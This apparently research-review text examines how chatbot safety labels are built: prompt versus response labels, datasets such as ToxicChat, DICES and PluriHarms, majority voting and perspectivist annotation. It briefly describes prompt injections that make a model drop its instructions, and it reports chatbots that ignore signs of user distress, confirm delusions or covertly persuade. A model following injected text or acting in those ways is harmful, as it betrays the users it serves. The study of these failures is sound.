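"Malicious" meant two things in this corpus. Of the 3,178 prompts with that label, 520 came from AdvBench, a collection of plainly harmful instructions. The other 2,658 came from two collections of prompt injections, texts written to make a model drop its instructions and follow new ones. An injection might tell a chatbot to forget its task and write a poem about cats. It would be labelled malicious, but a model that followed it would produce only a poem. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the two meanings differ,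 but their agreement figure covers both.

This mixing accounts for most of the gap. The seven models gave at most 3,640 replies to AdvBench prompts, while the two labels disagreed on about 20,780 pairs. Even if every AdvBench reply had been safe, injections would still account for at least 82% of the disagreements. If the researchers had left the injections out, agreement would have been between 84% and 91%, depending on how many of the harmful replies came from AdvBench, with no change in how any model behaved.

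The 50.46% figure also depends on the researchers' choice of prompts and models. Skilled jailbreak attempts would probably have drawn more harmful replies than AdvBench's blunt requests. Closed and frontier models, which the researchers did not test, might have refused more requests. It would therefore be a mistake to quote the figure as the general rate at which prompt labels are right.

At least one of the seven models gave a harmful reply to 509 of the prompts, or 8.5%. All seven did so on 18 of these prompts, and only one model did on 159. On 43 prompts, all three Gemma models gave harmful replies and no Llama or Qwen model did. The models therefore differed on 491 prompts, where a fixed prompt label can't match every model's response label, however "malicious" is defined.

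Some of that variation may be noise. Each model answered each prompt only once and might have answered differently on a second try. Mistakes by the judge would also often look like failures by a single model. The Gemma cluster is less likely to be noise, since related models share training data and methods.

### Refused jailbreak attempts in ToxicChat

Established datasets can contain the same mismatch because their builders labeled different parts of the exchange. *CourtGuard*, a system in which language models debate whether a reply breaks a written policy, encountered this mismatch when its verdicts contradicted benchmark labels. Three people reviewed the disputed cases, and the developers changed a label only if all three agreed with the system. They changed 39 of the 270 labels in their ToxicChat sample (14.44%).

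ToxicChat labels the user's prompt, so a jailbreak attempt is labelled positive even if the chatbot refuses it. CourtGuard's policies apply to the reply, so a refusal counts as safe. Some ToxicChat entries also had an empty reply, which can't harm anyone even if the prompt was toxic. CourtGuard's developers call this difference between the user's intent and a violation in the response an "objective mismatch", and they don't take the label changes as proof that the original labels were wrong. They also found disputes about sexual content and harassment where the policies drew the line in a different place from ToxicChat.

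The audit doesn't break down the 39 label changes by cause, but the classifiers' accuracy on the sample before and after it gives some indication. Accuracy rose from 66% to 77% for WildGuard and from 64% to 79% for the fine-tuned JailJudge, both of which judged the prompt together with the reply. It rose only from 62% to 64% for xGuard, which received just the prompt. This difference would be expected if the auditors had mostly replaced prompt labels with response labels, though a single prompt-only classifier is weak evidence. CourtGuard's rise from 72% to 86% is not evidence for this, because the auditors changed labels only in its favor.

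BeaverTails, another dataset in the audit, had a similar share of changed labels (14.67%). Its annotators judged each question and answer together and could call a pair safe if the answer neutralized the risk in the question. A refused jailbreak attempt is therefore labelled positive in ToxicChat but can be labelled safe in BeaverTails. A researcher who pooled the two datasets would train a classifier on contradictory labels for the same kind of exchange.

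### Harm that builds up over many turns

Labelling the prompt and the reply separately would settle these disputes, but some harms appear in neither. In *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) distinguish misuse, where a user intends to hurt others, from unintended harm to the user or to someone else. Misuse usually leaves a harmful request in the log. Someone who relies on a sympathetic chatbot for months and puts off seeing a doctor has requested nothing harmful and may have received only kind replies. In that case, every prompt and response label would be negative, and so would a conversation label computed from them with the "any" rule.

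In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) isolated the effect of spreading information across a conversation. They worked with three mental health support workers to write nine scenarios about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In each scenario, a user asks for help with everyday tasks, such as writing a message to a friend or making a meal from leftovers, and gives five hints of distress. The hints appeared either together in the 21st message or one at a time over the 21 messages. Two of the support workers then judged how strongly a good assistant should respond to the 21st message, from gently suggesting support to putting the task aside. Spreading the hints out changed only one worker's answer, in one scenario.

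It changed the models' behavior a great deal. The table gives the share of conversations in which each model met the support workers' standard.

| Model | Hints together (%) | Hints spread out (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97 | 87 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68 | 59 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59 | 3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 41 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39 | 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26 | 4 |

When the hints were spread out, Grok 4.3 ignored the user's distress completely in 57% of conversations. An annotator who looked only for harmful content would find nothing wrong with a helpful reply about pasta, because the failure is an omission. Annotators can notice it only if they have read the earlier messages and know what the assistant should have done. Peart and colleagues tested the models through a programming interface, without system prompts or the extra safeguards of consumer products, so the same models may do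 better in an app.

Judging whole conversations creates another difficulty, because the measured rate depends on the unit being labeled. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 114 conversations donated by adult users of Character.AI and Replika for behaviors linked to emotional overreliance, meaning reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. These behaviors appeared in 9.8% of users' messages but in 63.2% of conversations.

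Part of that difference is arithmetic. If each message independently had a 9.8% chance of containing such a behavior, a conversation with n user messages would contain at least one with probability

1 − (1 − 0.098)ⁿ

This rate is 64% for ten messages and 95% for thirty. In practice the behaviors probably cluster in certain conversations, so the rate should rise more slowly with length, but longer conversations are still more likely to be labelled positive. Two companion apps could have equally dependent users and very different conversation-level rates because people chat longer on one of them.

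Nguyen and colleagues also recorded overreliance separately from its consequences. They found observable harm to the user or the user's relationships in 12 of the 114 conversations (10.5%). If they had labelled every conversation with signs of overreliance "harmful", they would have counted 72 as harmful.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) made a similar distinction in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. A language model rated each relevant conversation on a four-step scale for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. It found severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, such as those where Claude confirmed a user's delusions. Signs that the user had actually adopted and acted on distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048%. The researchers regard their figures for actual harm as a lower bound, because people may act on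 bad advice without returning to the chat to mention it.

User complaints would be a poor check on such labels. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average. For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could analyze only one chat at a time, so they couldn't follow a person across conversations.

Some changes are visible only over this longer period. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers had adjusted some versions to seek a relationship with the user and others to avoid one. At first, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session this advantage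 had shrunk to 4 points, but participants' sadness at the end of conversations had grown, and it grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. The month of conversations did not discernibly improve participants' psychological or social health. Growing attachment isn't necessarily harm, but no label on a single transcript could have recorded this trend, which Kirk and colleagues found by questioning the same people repeatedly.

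Influence does not always accumulate in this way. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 participants. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's attitudes by 21 points. An annotator who read the covert arguments might well call them manipulative, but labelling their effect on the user would require evidence from the user.

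### The case for prompt labels

Prompt labels can't capture any of this, but many datasets use them because they have practical advantages. They don't depend on the model, so they remain usable when a new one comes out. Mishra and colleagues needed 6,000 prompt labels for their seven models, compared with 42,000 response labels, and an eighth model would require 6,000 more response labels but no new prompt labels. Prompt labels also identify the fixed set of harmful requests that researchers need to put to every model when they compare attack success rates.

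A filter that acts before the model starts writing can use only the user's side of the conversation. It is fast, avoids the computation needed to generate a reply, and ensures that nobody sees harmful text. Mishra and colleagues instead propose letting the model begin and stopping it if the reply turns harmful. They fine-tuned five classifiers on full replies and measured them by AUPRC, which summarizes precision and recall over all possible thresholds and would be about 0.04 for random guessing on this data. With the first 30% of a reply, the classifiers reached roughly 85% to 95% of their scores on full replies. With the prompt alone, four scored between 0.38 and 0.51, and the fifth, Llama Guard, fell from 0.885 to 0.05. Classifiers trained on prompts alone might have done better.

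Mishra and colleagues admit that waiting for part of the reply has risks. A user may see some harmful text before the system stops, and an attacker could ask the model to open with a harmless preamble. They suggest that operators keep filtering prompts for the most severe kinds of harm.

For everything else, they object that prompt filters block too much. Blocking every prompt labeled malicious in their corpus would have prevented about 97% of the harmful replies, but also about 14 safe replies for each harmful one. However, "safe" includes refusals, and users lose little when a filter blocks a request that the model would have refused anyway. A novelist loses much more when the filter blocks a request for a scene that the chatbot would have written without the recipe. To judge how much users would lose overall, an operator would need to know how many of the safe replies were useful, which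 neither prompt labels nor binary response labels record.

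## Reducing many annotators' judgments to one vote

Careful annotators may disagree even when a dataset specifies exactly which harm and which part of an exchange its labels cover. Dataset builders then usually publish the majority answer. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) described this kind of aggregation as still the most common way of dealing with disagreement.

### What a majority vote assumes

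The usual argument for majority vote assumes that every item has one right answer and that annotators make their mistakes independently. If each of three annotators is right with probability p, at least two of them are right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.8, this is 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896, so three annotators who are each right 80% of the time produce labels that are right 89.6% of the time. Five would reach 94.2%. Builders can improve their labels by adding annotators, without finding better ones.

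Plank's example of a question suited to majority vote is whether a picture contains a bird. Some questions about chatbots are similar, such as whether a reply includes a street address. People who look carefully will nearly always agree, so an answer that differs from the rest is probably a mistake.

Voting helps less when annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose three annotators are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. Now suppose that on half the items, all three follow the same ambiguous guideline and give the same answer, which is still right 80% of the time. The second and third votes add nothing on those items, so overall accuracy falls to 84.8%. Voting lowers accuracy when most annotators are wrong. If only 40% of annotators recognize a certain kind of polite jailbreak attempt, a majority of three will recognize it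 35.2% of the time and a majority of five 31.7%.

The assumption of a single right answer causes a different problem. Suppose that 30% of a population would call a reply unsafe after reading it carefully, that 70% would call it safe, and that nobody has made a mistake. A randomly chosen panel of three will label the reply "unsafe" with probability

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

A panel like this labels the reply "safe" with probability 0.784, so two research groups that each recruit such a panel will publish different labels for the same reply about 34% of the time (2 × 0.216 × 0.784). More than half of the panels that choose "safe" include one person who disagreed, which the label does not show.

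A larger panel makes the label more stable. With 101 annotators, it would almost always be "safe", so two panels would hardly ever contradict each other, and the data would no longer show that 30% of annotators find the reply unsafe. This is an improvement if the builders want to know what most people would call unsafe. If they want to identify replies that a substantial minority would find unsafe, "safe" is the wrong label, and a larger panel produces it more often.

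### Weighted votes

Some methods give more weight to annotators who are more often right, although nobody knows the right answers in advance. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) traces many of these methods to one that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, which estimates the answers and the annotators' error rates together. The calculation can start with the majority vote as the label for each item. It compares each annotator's judgments with these labels to estimate how often that person calls harmful items safe and safe items harmful. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to the more accurate annotators, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

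In symbols, each item i has one hidden true label z, and each annotator j has a set of error rates aⱼ. The probability of all the answers yᵢⱼ that annotators gave on item i is

Σ_z P(z) ∏ⱼ P(yᵢⱼ | z, aⱼ)

and the method looks for the error rates that make the answers on all items together as likely as possible.

Suppose the method has estimated that one annotator is right 95% of the time and two others 70% of the time, whichever label is true. The first calls a reply unsafe and the others call it safe. If both labels were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the reply is unsafe is

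(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3) / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 0.78

so the single better annotator outvotes the other two. That is a clear gain over counting heads if the two really are careless.

But the formula contains one z per item, so the method shares majority vote's assumption of a single right answer. In this model, an annotator who consistently applies a stricter standard than most looks like someone who raises many false alarms. If 30% of annotators share that standard, the method will tend to treat the other 70% as correct and give the 30% less weight. It may then overrule them even on panels where they hold two of the three votes. Xu and Jurgens mention a 2025 method, NUTMEG, that estimates one true label per item for each demographic subgroup, rather than one for all annotators.

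### The perspectivist case

Perspectivists object to the assumption itself. In the experiments behind *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015), annotators read sentences from medical texts and chose the relation between two highlighted terms. They all agreed that a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus expresses "treats". They disagreed about a sentence saying that, when antibiotics were in short supply, people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. That sentence implies that antibiotics treat typhus but doesn't state it. Aroyo and Welty concluded that such disagreement is "not noise but signal", because it identifies sentences that express a relation unclearly.

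Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty listed seven "myths" of annotation: that there is one truth, that disagreement is bad, that detailed guidelines help, that one annotator is enough, that experts are better, that all examples are equal, and that labels stay valid forever. In their view, very detailed guidelines raise agreement by making people choose answers they may not believe. In one task, experts agreed with one another on only 30% of the sentences, and they tended to mark relations they knew to be true even when the sentence did not express them.

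Aroyo and Welty classify annotators as low quality if they consistently disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with any other individual. This is a sensible way to catch people who click at random, but it would also catch the only annotator from a small community, who recognizes a slur the others have never heard.

Plank prefers the term "human label variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that two answers cannot both be right. She distinguishes this variation from errors such as lapses of attention, but acknowledges that researchers still find the two hard to separate. In a review of annotation research from 2020 to 2025, Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) use harsher language, describing a "consensus trap" in which researchers dismiss disagreement as technical noise.

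Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, extend the argument to subjects that seem objective. They cite a study in which 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images and none agreed with the majority on more than 89% of them. They take this to mean that the majority labels represented nobody's judgment well. But the same result could occur if, as the conventional view holds, every radiologist sometimes makes mistakes and the majority makes fewer. The level of agreement alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

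They also distinguish two degrees of perspectivism. Weak perspectivists collect many judgments of each item but may still reduce them to one label, even by a vote. Strong perspectivists keep all the judgments when they train or test a system. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) defines the weak form slightly differently, as collecting and analyzing individual labels without using them for training or testing. A dataset builder who pays for seven labels per item and publishes only the majority label is therefore a weak perspectivist by the first definition, although the dataset's users see no individual judgments.

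Scoring a detector against the majority vote can give a very different result from scoring it against all the annotators' judgments. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research in which a detector of toxic comments seemed nearly perfect, with an AUROC of 0.95, but fell to 0.73 when the researchers properly accounted for annotators outside the majority. Part of that drop would remain however good the detector became, because no single verdict can match the judgments of people who disagree.

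### Soft labels, annotator models and juries

The simplest way to keep disagreement in a dataset is to publish a soft label, the share of annotators who chose each option. The reply that 30% of people find unsafe would get a label of 0.3. Researchers can then test whether a model predicts the share instead of only the winner, for example with cross-entropy. If q is the share of annotators who said "unsafe" and p is the probability that the model gives to "unsafe", this is

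−[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

and lower values are better. With q = 0.3, a model that outputs 0.3 scores 0.61 and one that outputs 0.01 scores 1.39. Both models would count as correct against a majority label of "safe", although one of them has missed nearly all of the disagreement. Plank found that most papers presenting new ways to learn from disagreement nevertheless tested their models against single labels.

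Gordon and colleagues point out that a designer acting on disagreement needs to know who disagrees and why, and that a soft label shows only how many people do. A label of 0.3 could mean that people of every background are divided in the same way, or that nearly all members of a targeted minority object and almost nobody else does.

Some researchers therefore train models to predict each annotator's answer. In one design that Xu and Jurgens describe, a shared network processes the text and passes the result to a separate output layer for each annotator. Separate layers become unwieldy with thousands of annotators, so other designs represent each annotator by a list of numbers, called an embedding, which a single network combines with the text. Annotators who answer alike tend to get similar embeddings, so the model can draw on one person's answers when predicting another's.

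Jury learning uses such a model to make decisions. A developer specifies a jury, for example six women and six men drawn equally from four ethnic groups. The system picks matching people from the dataset's annotators, predicts how each would rate a new comment, and averages the ratings. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and outputs the median of their averages. It also shows how each juror would have voted and can find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

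Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for judging toxic comments. Their juries gave non-white people 2.9 times the representation they had in the original dataset, and changed 14% of the classifications. These changes show that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the new verdicts are better. The jury learning model predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on aggregated labels. Jury learning still produces a single verdict, but its advantage is that developers have to choose the voters openly instead of accepting whoever happened to label the data.

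### DICES and differences between groups

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, note that most annotation tasks use only three to five annotators per conversation, which is enough for a rough soft label but too few to compare groups of annotators. They therefore collected at least 60 judgments of each conversation. The conversations came from a corpus of about 8,000, each at most five turns long, in which people had tried to provoke unsafe replies. The annotators read each conversation and judged the chatbot's last reply.

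| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Annotators | 173, in the United States and India | 123, in the United States |
| Judgments per conversation | 60 to 70 | 123, or 104 after exclusions |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |
| Share of the conversations each annotator judged | part | all |

The questions covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy on polarizing topics and endorsements. Annotators could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". Aroyo and colleagues then combined each annotator's answers into one overall judgment using the "any" rule. The judgment was unsafe if the annotator answered "yes" to any question, unsure if they gave no "yes" but at least one "unsure", and safe if they answered "no" to every question. In DICES-350, 33% of these overall judgments were unsafe, 6% were unsure and just over 60%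 were safe. The conversations were deliberately provocative, so the 33% is not a rate for ordinary use.

Aroyo and colleagues found that racial and ethnic groups differed in how much their members agreed with one another, but the result depended on the statistic. Latine annotators agreed significantly more than other groups did on a measure of inter-rater reliability. When agreement was measured as the share of annotators who chose the most popular answer, white annotators agreed most and multiracial annotators least. A likely reason is that reliability coefficients such as kappa tend to be lower when one answer dominates. These findings don't show that one group finds more conversations unsafe than another, because a group's members could also agree that a reply is harmless.

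The largest reported gap was between the crowd and the company's own safety experts, whose label differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of the conversations in DICES-350. The experts called a conversation unsafe when the crowd majority called it safe in 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. The crowd was more lenient even though a single "yes" among 16 questions was enough to count as an unsafe judgment. This may be partly because the experts also write the guidelines for annotators, so they know what the policy forbids. Expert labels are probably better for measuring breaches of policy, while the crowd's answers, preferably before they are reduced to a majority vote, are better evidence of how users would react.

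### What traits explain in PluriHarms

In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) investigated how much such differences depend on the annotators and how much on the prompts. They took 5,692 prompts from an existing safety benchmark and had a language model write 11 versions of each, from completely benign to unmistakably harmful. An algorithm then selected 150 prompts on varied topics, mostly from the middle of the range. Each of 100 annotators rated all 150 on a scale from 0 to 100. The example for the bottom of the scale was a question about the weather in Seattle, and the example for the top was a question about trafficking children.

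The ratings broadly followed the intended levels, with a correlation of 0.59. Annotators disagreed most at middle-to-high levels, from 0.4 to 0.8. One prompt that divided them was a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm. A dataset that contains only obvious cases would make annotators seem to agree more than they do.

Li and colleagues then tried to predict the ratings. Features of the prompts, such as the kind of harmful action involved, explained 27.3% of the variance. The annotators' traits, including demographics and psychological measures, explained 2.3%, and including interactions between these traits raised this to 6.9%. People who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher ratings on average, while more educated, male or liberal annotators gave lower ones. Race and ethnicity did not predict average ratings.

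Li and colleagues argue that the 2.3% reflects a real pattern and that their study's design kept it small. Every annotator rated every prompt, and traits such as education don't change from one prompt to the next, so traits alone can explain only why some people give higher ratings than others overall. The 2.3% would be nearly a quarter of what traits could explain if differences between people's average ratings made up 10% of the total variance, and less than a tenth if they made up 30%.

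A skeptic can reply that 2.3% is very little to learn from so many questions about a person, including their politics, religion, moral values and empathy. This reading is more relevant to someone who wants to predict an individual's rating from a demographic profile. Individual differences may still matter, because people with the same profile may disagree for reasons the questionnaires missed. Safety models that Li and colleagues adapted to individual annotators predicted ratings significantly better, though with much room for improvement.

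Comparing 27.3% with 2.3% can also mislead, since neither figure measures disagreement about a particular prompt. Prompt features explain why annotators in general rate one prompt higher than another, and an average or majority vote largely keeps that information. To explain why two people disagree about one prompt but agree on the next, researchers need to measure how annotators' traits interact with prompts. Li and colleagues found only small interactions of this kind. For example, political affiliation affected how strongly people reacted to prompts involving harm to children.

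### Objections to perspectivism

In *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, Valette (2024) accuses perspectivists of confusing sincerity with truth. Someone may sincerely believe that a chatbot's advice about a drug dose is harmless and be wrong. Aroyo and Welty are open to this criticism because they present their approach as a new theory of truth, but perspectivism doesn't need one. A pharmacologist's answer should override a hundred sincere votes on whether a dose is lethal, but the sincere reactions of a religion's followers are a large part of the evidence on whether a joke insults them.

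Valette also objects that annotation is tedious, solitary and badly paid, so variation in the labels may come from exhaustion instead of differing points of view. In DICES-350, for example, the median annotator spent two minutes on each conversation, or almost 12 hours for all 350, and the researchers excluded 19 of the 123 annotators for poor work. Perspectivists can rightly reply that individual labels and response times reveal such problems, but revealing them doesn't improve anyone's job, and collecting a hundred judgments per item exposes more people to disturbing text. Valette recommends broader judgments by more skilled and better-paid people.

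Estimates of a small group's views are imprecise. DICES-350 kept 22 Latine annotators. If 30% of the wider Latine population would call a conversation unsafe, the share in a sample of that size has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Dividing all 104 annotators into five racial or ethnic groups and three age groups leaves about seven people in each combination, and the standard error rises to 17 points. Researchers can get steadier estimates by combining many conversations or by using the other annotators' data to inform each annotator's estimate, but they can't say with confidence how a small group views one reply.

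Predicting people's judgments from their group also risks stereotyping them. Xu and Jurgens warn against the ecological fallacy, which is assuming that a pattern in a group holds for each member. Gordon and colleagues try to avoid it by modeling individual jurors, so that two Black women on a jury can vote differently. The risk is greater when a language model simulates the annotators. In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 2, by then an old model, descriptions of the six people who had labeled a set of tweets about Brexit for hate speech. The simulated annotators agreed with one another far more than the people had, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic similar to kappa) of at least 0.58 compared with 0.35. The persona of a Muslim migrant matched two annotators from the Western comparison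 group. A newer model might do better, but researchers would need labels from real people to find out.

Those labels are expensive. A budget of 10,000 judgments covers about 3,300 items with three annotators each, or 100 items with 100 annotators each. Aroyo and Welty found that the spread of answers in their medical task stabilized at about 15 annotators per sentence. With 15 annotators per item, the same budget would cover about 670 items. Plank suggests that builders who can't afford this for a whole dataset should at least publish individual labels for a small part of it.

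In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets and found no significant sign that predictions were worse for annotators who had supplied fewer labels. They compared annotators within each dataset, so the result doesn't show that a small dataset is enough.

Less encouragingly for perspectivists, they also found that the algorithms did worse on annotators who disagreed more with others. Each standard deviation of extra disagreement went with a rise of 0.025 in the normalized squared error, which for a model that gives yes-or-no answers would mean 2.5 more mistakes per 100 predictions. The effect is modest, but it falls on the people whose views majority vote already discards. Some of them may be careless and therefore hard for any model to predict, and the study can't separate them from people with unusual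 but consistent views. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that builders who want better predictions should write guidelines that increase agreement. Aroyo and Welty would object that the predictions might improve only because the guidelines had stopped people from expressing what they thought.

### Disagreement about which harm

Perspectivist methods preserve differences between people, but they can't restore differences between harms that the question has already merged. Suppose five annotators judge one reply under the "any" rule and, as with the role-play exchange, those who object do so for different reasons:

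| Annotator | Bias | Misinformation | Dangerous advice | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | Unsafe |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Unsafe |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | Unsafe |
| 4 | No | No | No | Safe |
| 5 | No | No | No | Safe |
| Share who see harm | 20% | 20% | 20% | 60% |

The soft label of 0.6 for the composite question shows that three of the five annotators judged the reply unsafe, but not that four of the five found each specific harm absent. The final label also depends on the order of aggregation. Applying the "any" rule to each annotator's judgments and then taking a vote labels the reply unsafe, but voting on each harm and then applying the "any" rule labels it safe.

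More generally, if sₖ is the share of annotators who see harm k, the composite share s can lie anywhere within these limits:

max(sₖ) ≤ s ≤ min(1, Σ sₖ)

A soft label of 0.6 could therefore also mean that three annotators in five agree on a single harm. Adding annotators would make the 0.6 more precise but wouldn't distinguish these cases. A model that predicts each person's overall answer has the same limitation, and so does a jury that votes on the composite question.

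Occasional slips also add up across questions. If an annotator has an independent 2% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each question, the chance of at least one wrong "yes" is about 28% for the 16 questions in DICES-350 (1 − 0.98¹⁶) and about 38% for the 24 in DICES-990. Real slips probably cluster among a few careless people, which would lower these figures. Even so, a harmless reply could get a soft label well above zero, and a higher one in DICES-990 than in DICES-350 just because the annotators answered more questions.

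DICES includes annotators' separate answers about each kind of harm, so researchers can check which harms led to an overall judgment. They can also handle each harm differently, for instance by asking an expert about misinformation and keeping the range of opinions about bias. In PluriHarms, annotators gave only one harmfulness rating per prompt. Models supplied the categories of harmful action and effect, so a rating of 70 can't be traced to the harm the annotator had in mind.

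*SimBench* (2025), which tests how well language models predict the spread of human answers, includes an example of a composite question about a conversation from DICES-990. In the conversation, a user has said they are fine, and the chatbot replies that they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to. The question lists violence, unsafe advice, stereotypes, conspiracy theories and other problems, then asks whether the reply is unsafe overall for any reason. One person might answer "yes" because the chatbot seems to be abandoning someone in distress, and another because it sounds manipulative. A model could predict the share of "yes" answers exactly without identifying either concern.

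## Mistakes, unclear rules and different values as sources of disagreement

A user writes an insulting message about immigrants. The chatbot replies that it would rather talk about something else and suggests a glass of wine. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators mark the reply safe and 40 mark it unsafe. The majority vote is "safe" and the soft label is 0.4, but neither shows why 40 people objected.

Some annotators may have judged the user's message instead of the reply. The guidelines may forbid "accepting" hateful remarks without specifying whether changing the subject counts as acceptance, so each annotator had to guess. The annotators may have understood the question the same way but disagreed about whether a chatbot should object to racism. Or the label may combine several questions, in which case 20 annotators may have objected to the chatbot's silence about the insult and 20 to its advice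 to drink.

| Cause of the 60-40 split | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Some annotators judged the wrong message | Train annotators and check their work |
| The rule doesn't cover changing the subject | Rewrite the rule and relabel the affected items |
| Annotators differ about what a chatbot should do | Decide whose view counts, or report the views separately |
| Annotators objected to different harms | Split the label |

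*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of disagreement. It calls misreadings of the task "operational failures", gaps in the rules "policy ambiguity" and differing views "value pluralism". The researchers object that majority vote treats all three alike. They also note that annotators may confuse prompt and reply when a dataset has one label for both, but they do not list merged questions as a separate source.

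The wrong remedy for disagreement can make labels worse. Retraining labelers whose values differ from the builders' may only teach them to hide their views. If builders instead keep every label as a perspective, they may preserve mistakes, such as a score of 0.4 that exists because 40 of 100 labelers judged a message the chatbot didn't write.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend small pilot studies in which researchers examine the disagreements and ask whether a clearer task would remove them. They warn that fatigue and error will cause some of the disagreement even when people must draw on their own beliefs, as in identifying sexist language.

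Builders could also ask annotators for their reasons. Oesterling and colleagues object that explanations take time to collect and that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision, so they try to infer the reasons from the labels alone.

### Fitting a rule set to each annotator

Their tool is the Annotator Policy Model, a simple, readable model that imitates one annotator. To build these models, the researchers first needed a list of concepts, so they had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, list the words and phrases in BeaverTails that were relevant to safety. They removed near-duplicates, grouped the rest and had GPT-4o name each group, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition". This left 483 concepts.

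Software then compared the meaning of each text with each concept and marked the closest matches as present, about ten per text on average. The researchers wanted the concepts to describe what a text mentions without judging whether the mention is harmful. Differences between two annotators' rules should then come from how they weigh the same facts.

Finally, the researchers fitted a model to each annotator's labels. One version is a logistic regression:

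P(unsafe) = σ(b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ), with every wⱼ ≥ 0

Here cⱼ is 1 if concept j is present and 0 otherwise, wⱼ is the weight that the annotator seems to give it, b is a starting value, and σ converts the sum into a probability. Because no weight can be negative, a concept can make "unsafe" more likely but never less likely. The other version is a list of conditions, for example:

unsafe if (weapon AND instructions) OR (drug AND child)

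This second version spells out one annotator's own "any" rule. In principle, a reader can see from it which harms that person's "unsafe" combines.

The researchers first tested the method on five language models acting as annotators: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and three of Alibaba's Qwen models. Any two of these models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the BeaverTails replies about drugs and weapons. Each model's rule set predicted that model's labels on new items with 71% to 83% accuracy on BeaverTails and 74% to 80% on WildGuardMix. Rule sets fitted to BeaverTails' original human labels were more accurate, at 90% and 91%.

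Two models that disagree on 10% to 20% of replies agree on 80% to 90%, so another model's labels would usually have predicted an annotator's labels better than the annotator's own rule set did. The rule sets also missed many positives. For example, the rule set for Qwen3-4B caught only 47% of the BeaverTails replies that the model had marked unsafe. Two annotators' rule sets may therefore differ because they fit the labels poorly.

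Two further tests were more favorable. The researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the rule sets recovered the difference. However, a difference that broad and deliberate is much easier to detect than one person's view of changing the subject. The researchers also had GPT-4o edit unsafe texts to remove the concepts a rule set relied on. The annotator and the rule set agreed on most of the edited texts, which suggests that the rules often identified something that mattered to the annotator. Some edits were poor, such as those that added a disclaimer but left the dangerous content in place.

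### What the rules found in DICES

Oesterling and colleagues then studied the people who had labeled the 350-conversation part of DICES by judging the chatbot's last reply in each conversation. They made a new list of concepts that included behavior, such as "model: asks a follow-up question", and compared each person's rules with rules fitted to the company experts' labels.

Some annotators marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user had been offensive, even if the chatbot's reply was harmless. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, and others when it asked follow-up questions, which can invite more talk about a harmful topic. Oesterling and colleagues treat judging the user's message instead of the reply as a mistake, and the other objections as signs of an unclear policy.

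Annotators who judged the user's message were probably not simply making a mistake. The annotation screen highlighted the last reply, but Aroyo and colleagues describe several of the questions as asking whether "the conversation" contains harm. If annotators saw similar wording, those who counted the user's insults were arguably answering the question they were asked. The possible harms also included replies that condone a user's abuse of the chatbot, which annotators could recognize only by judging what the user wrote.

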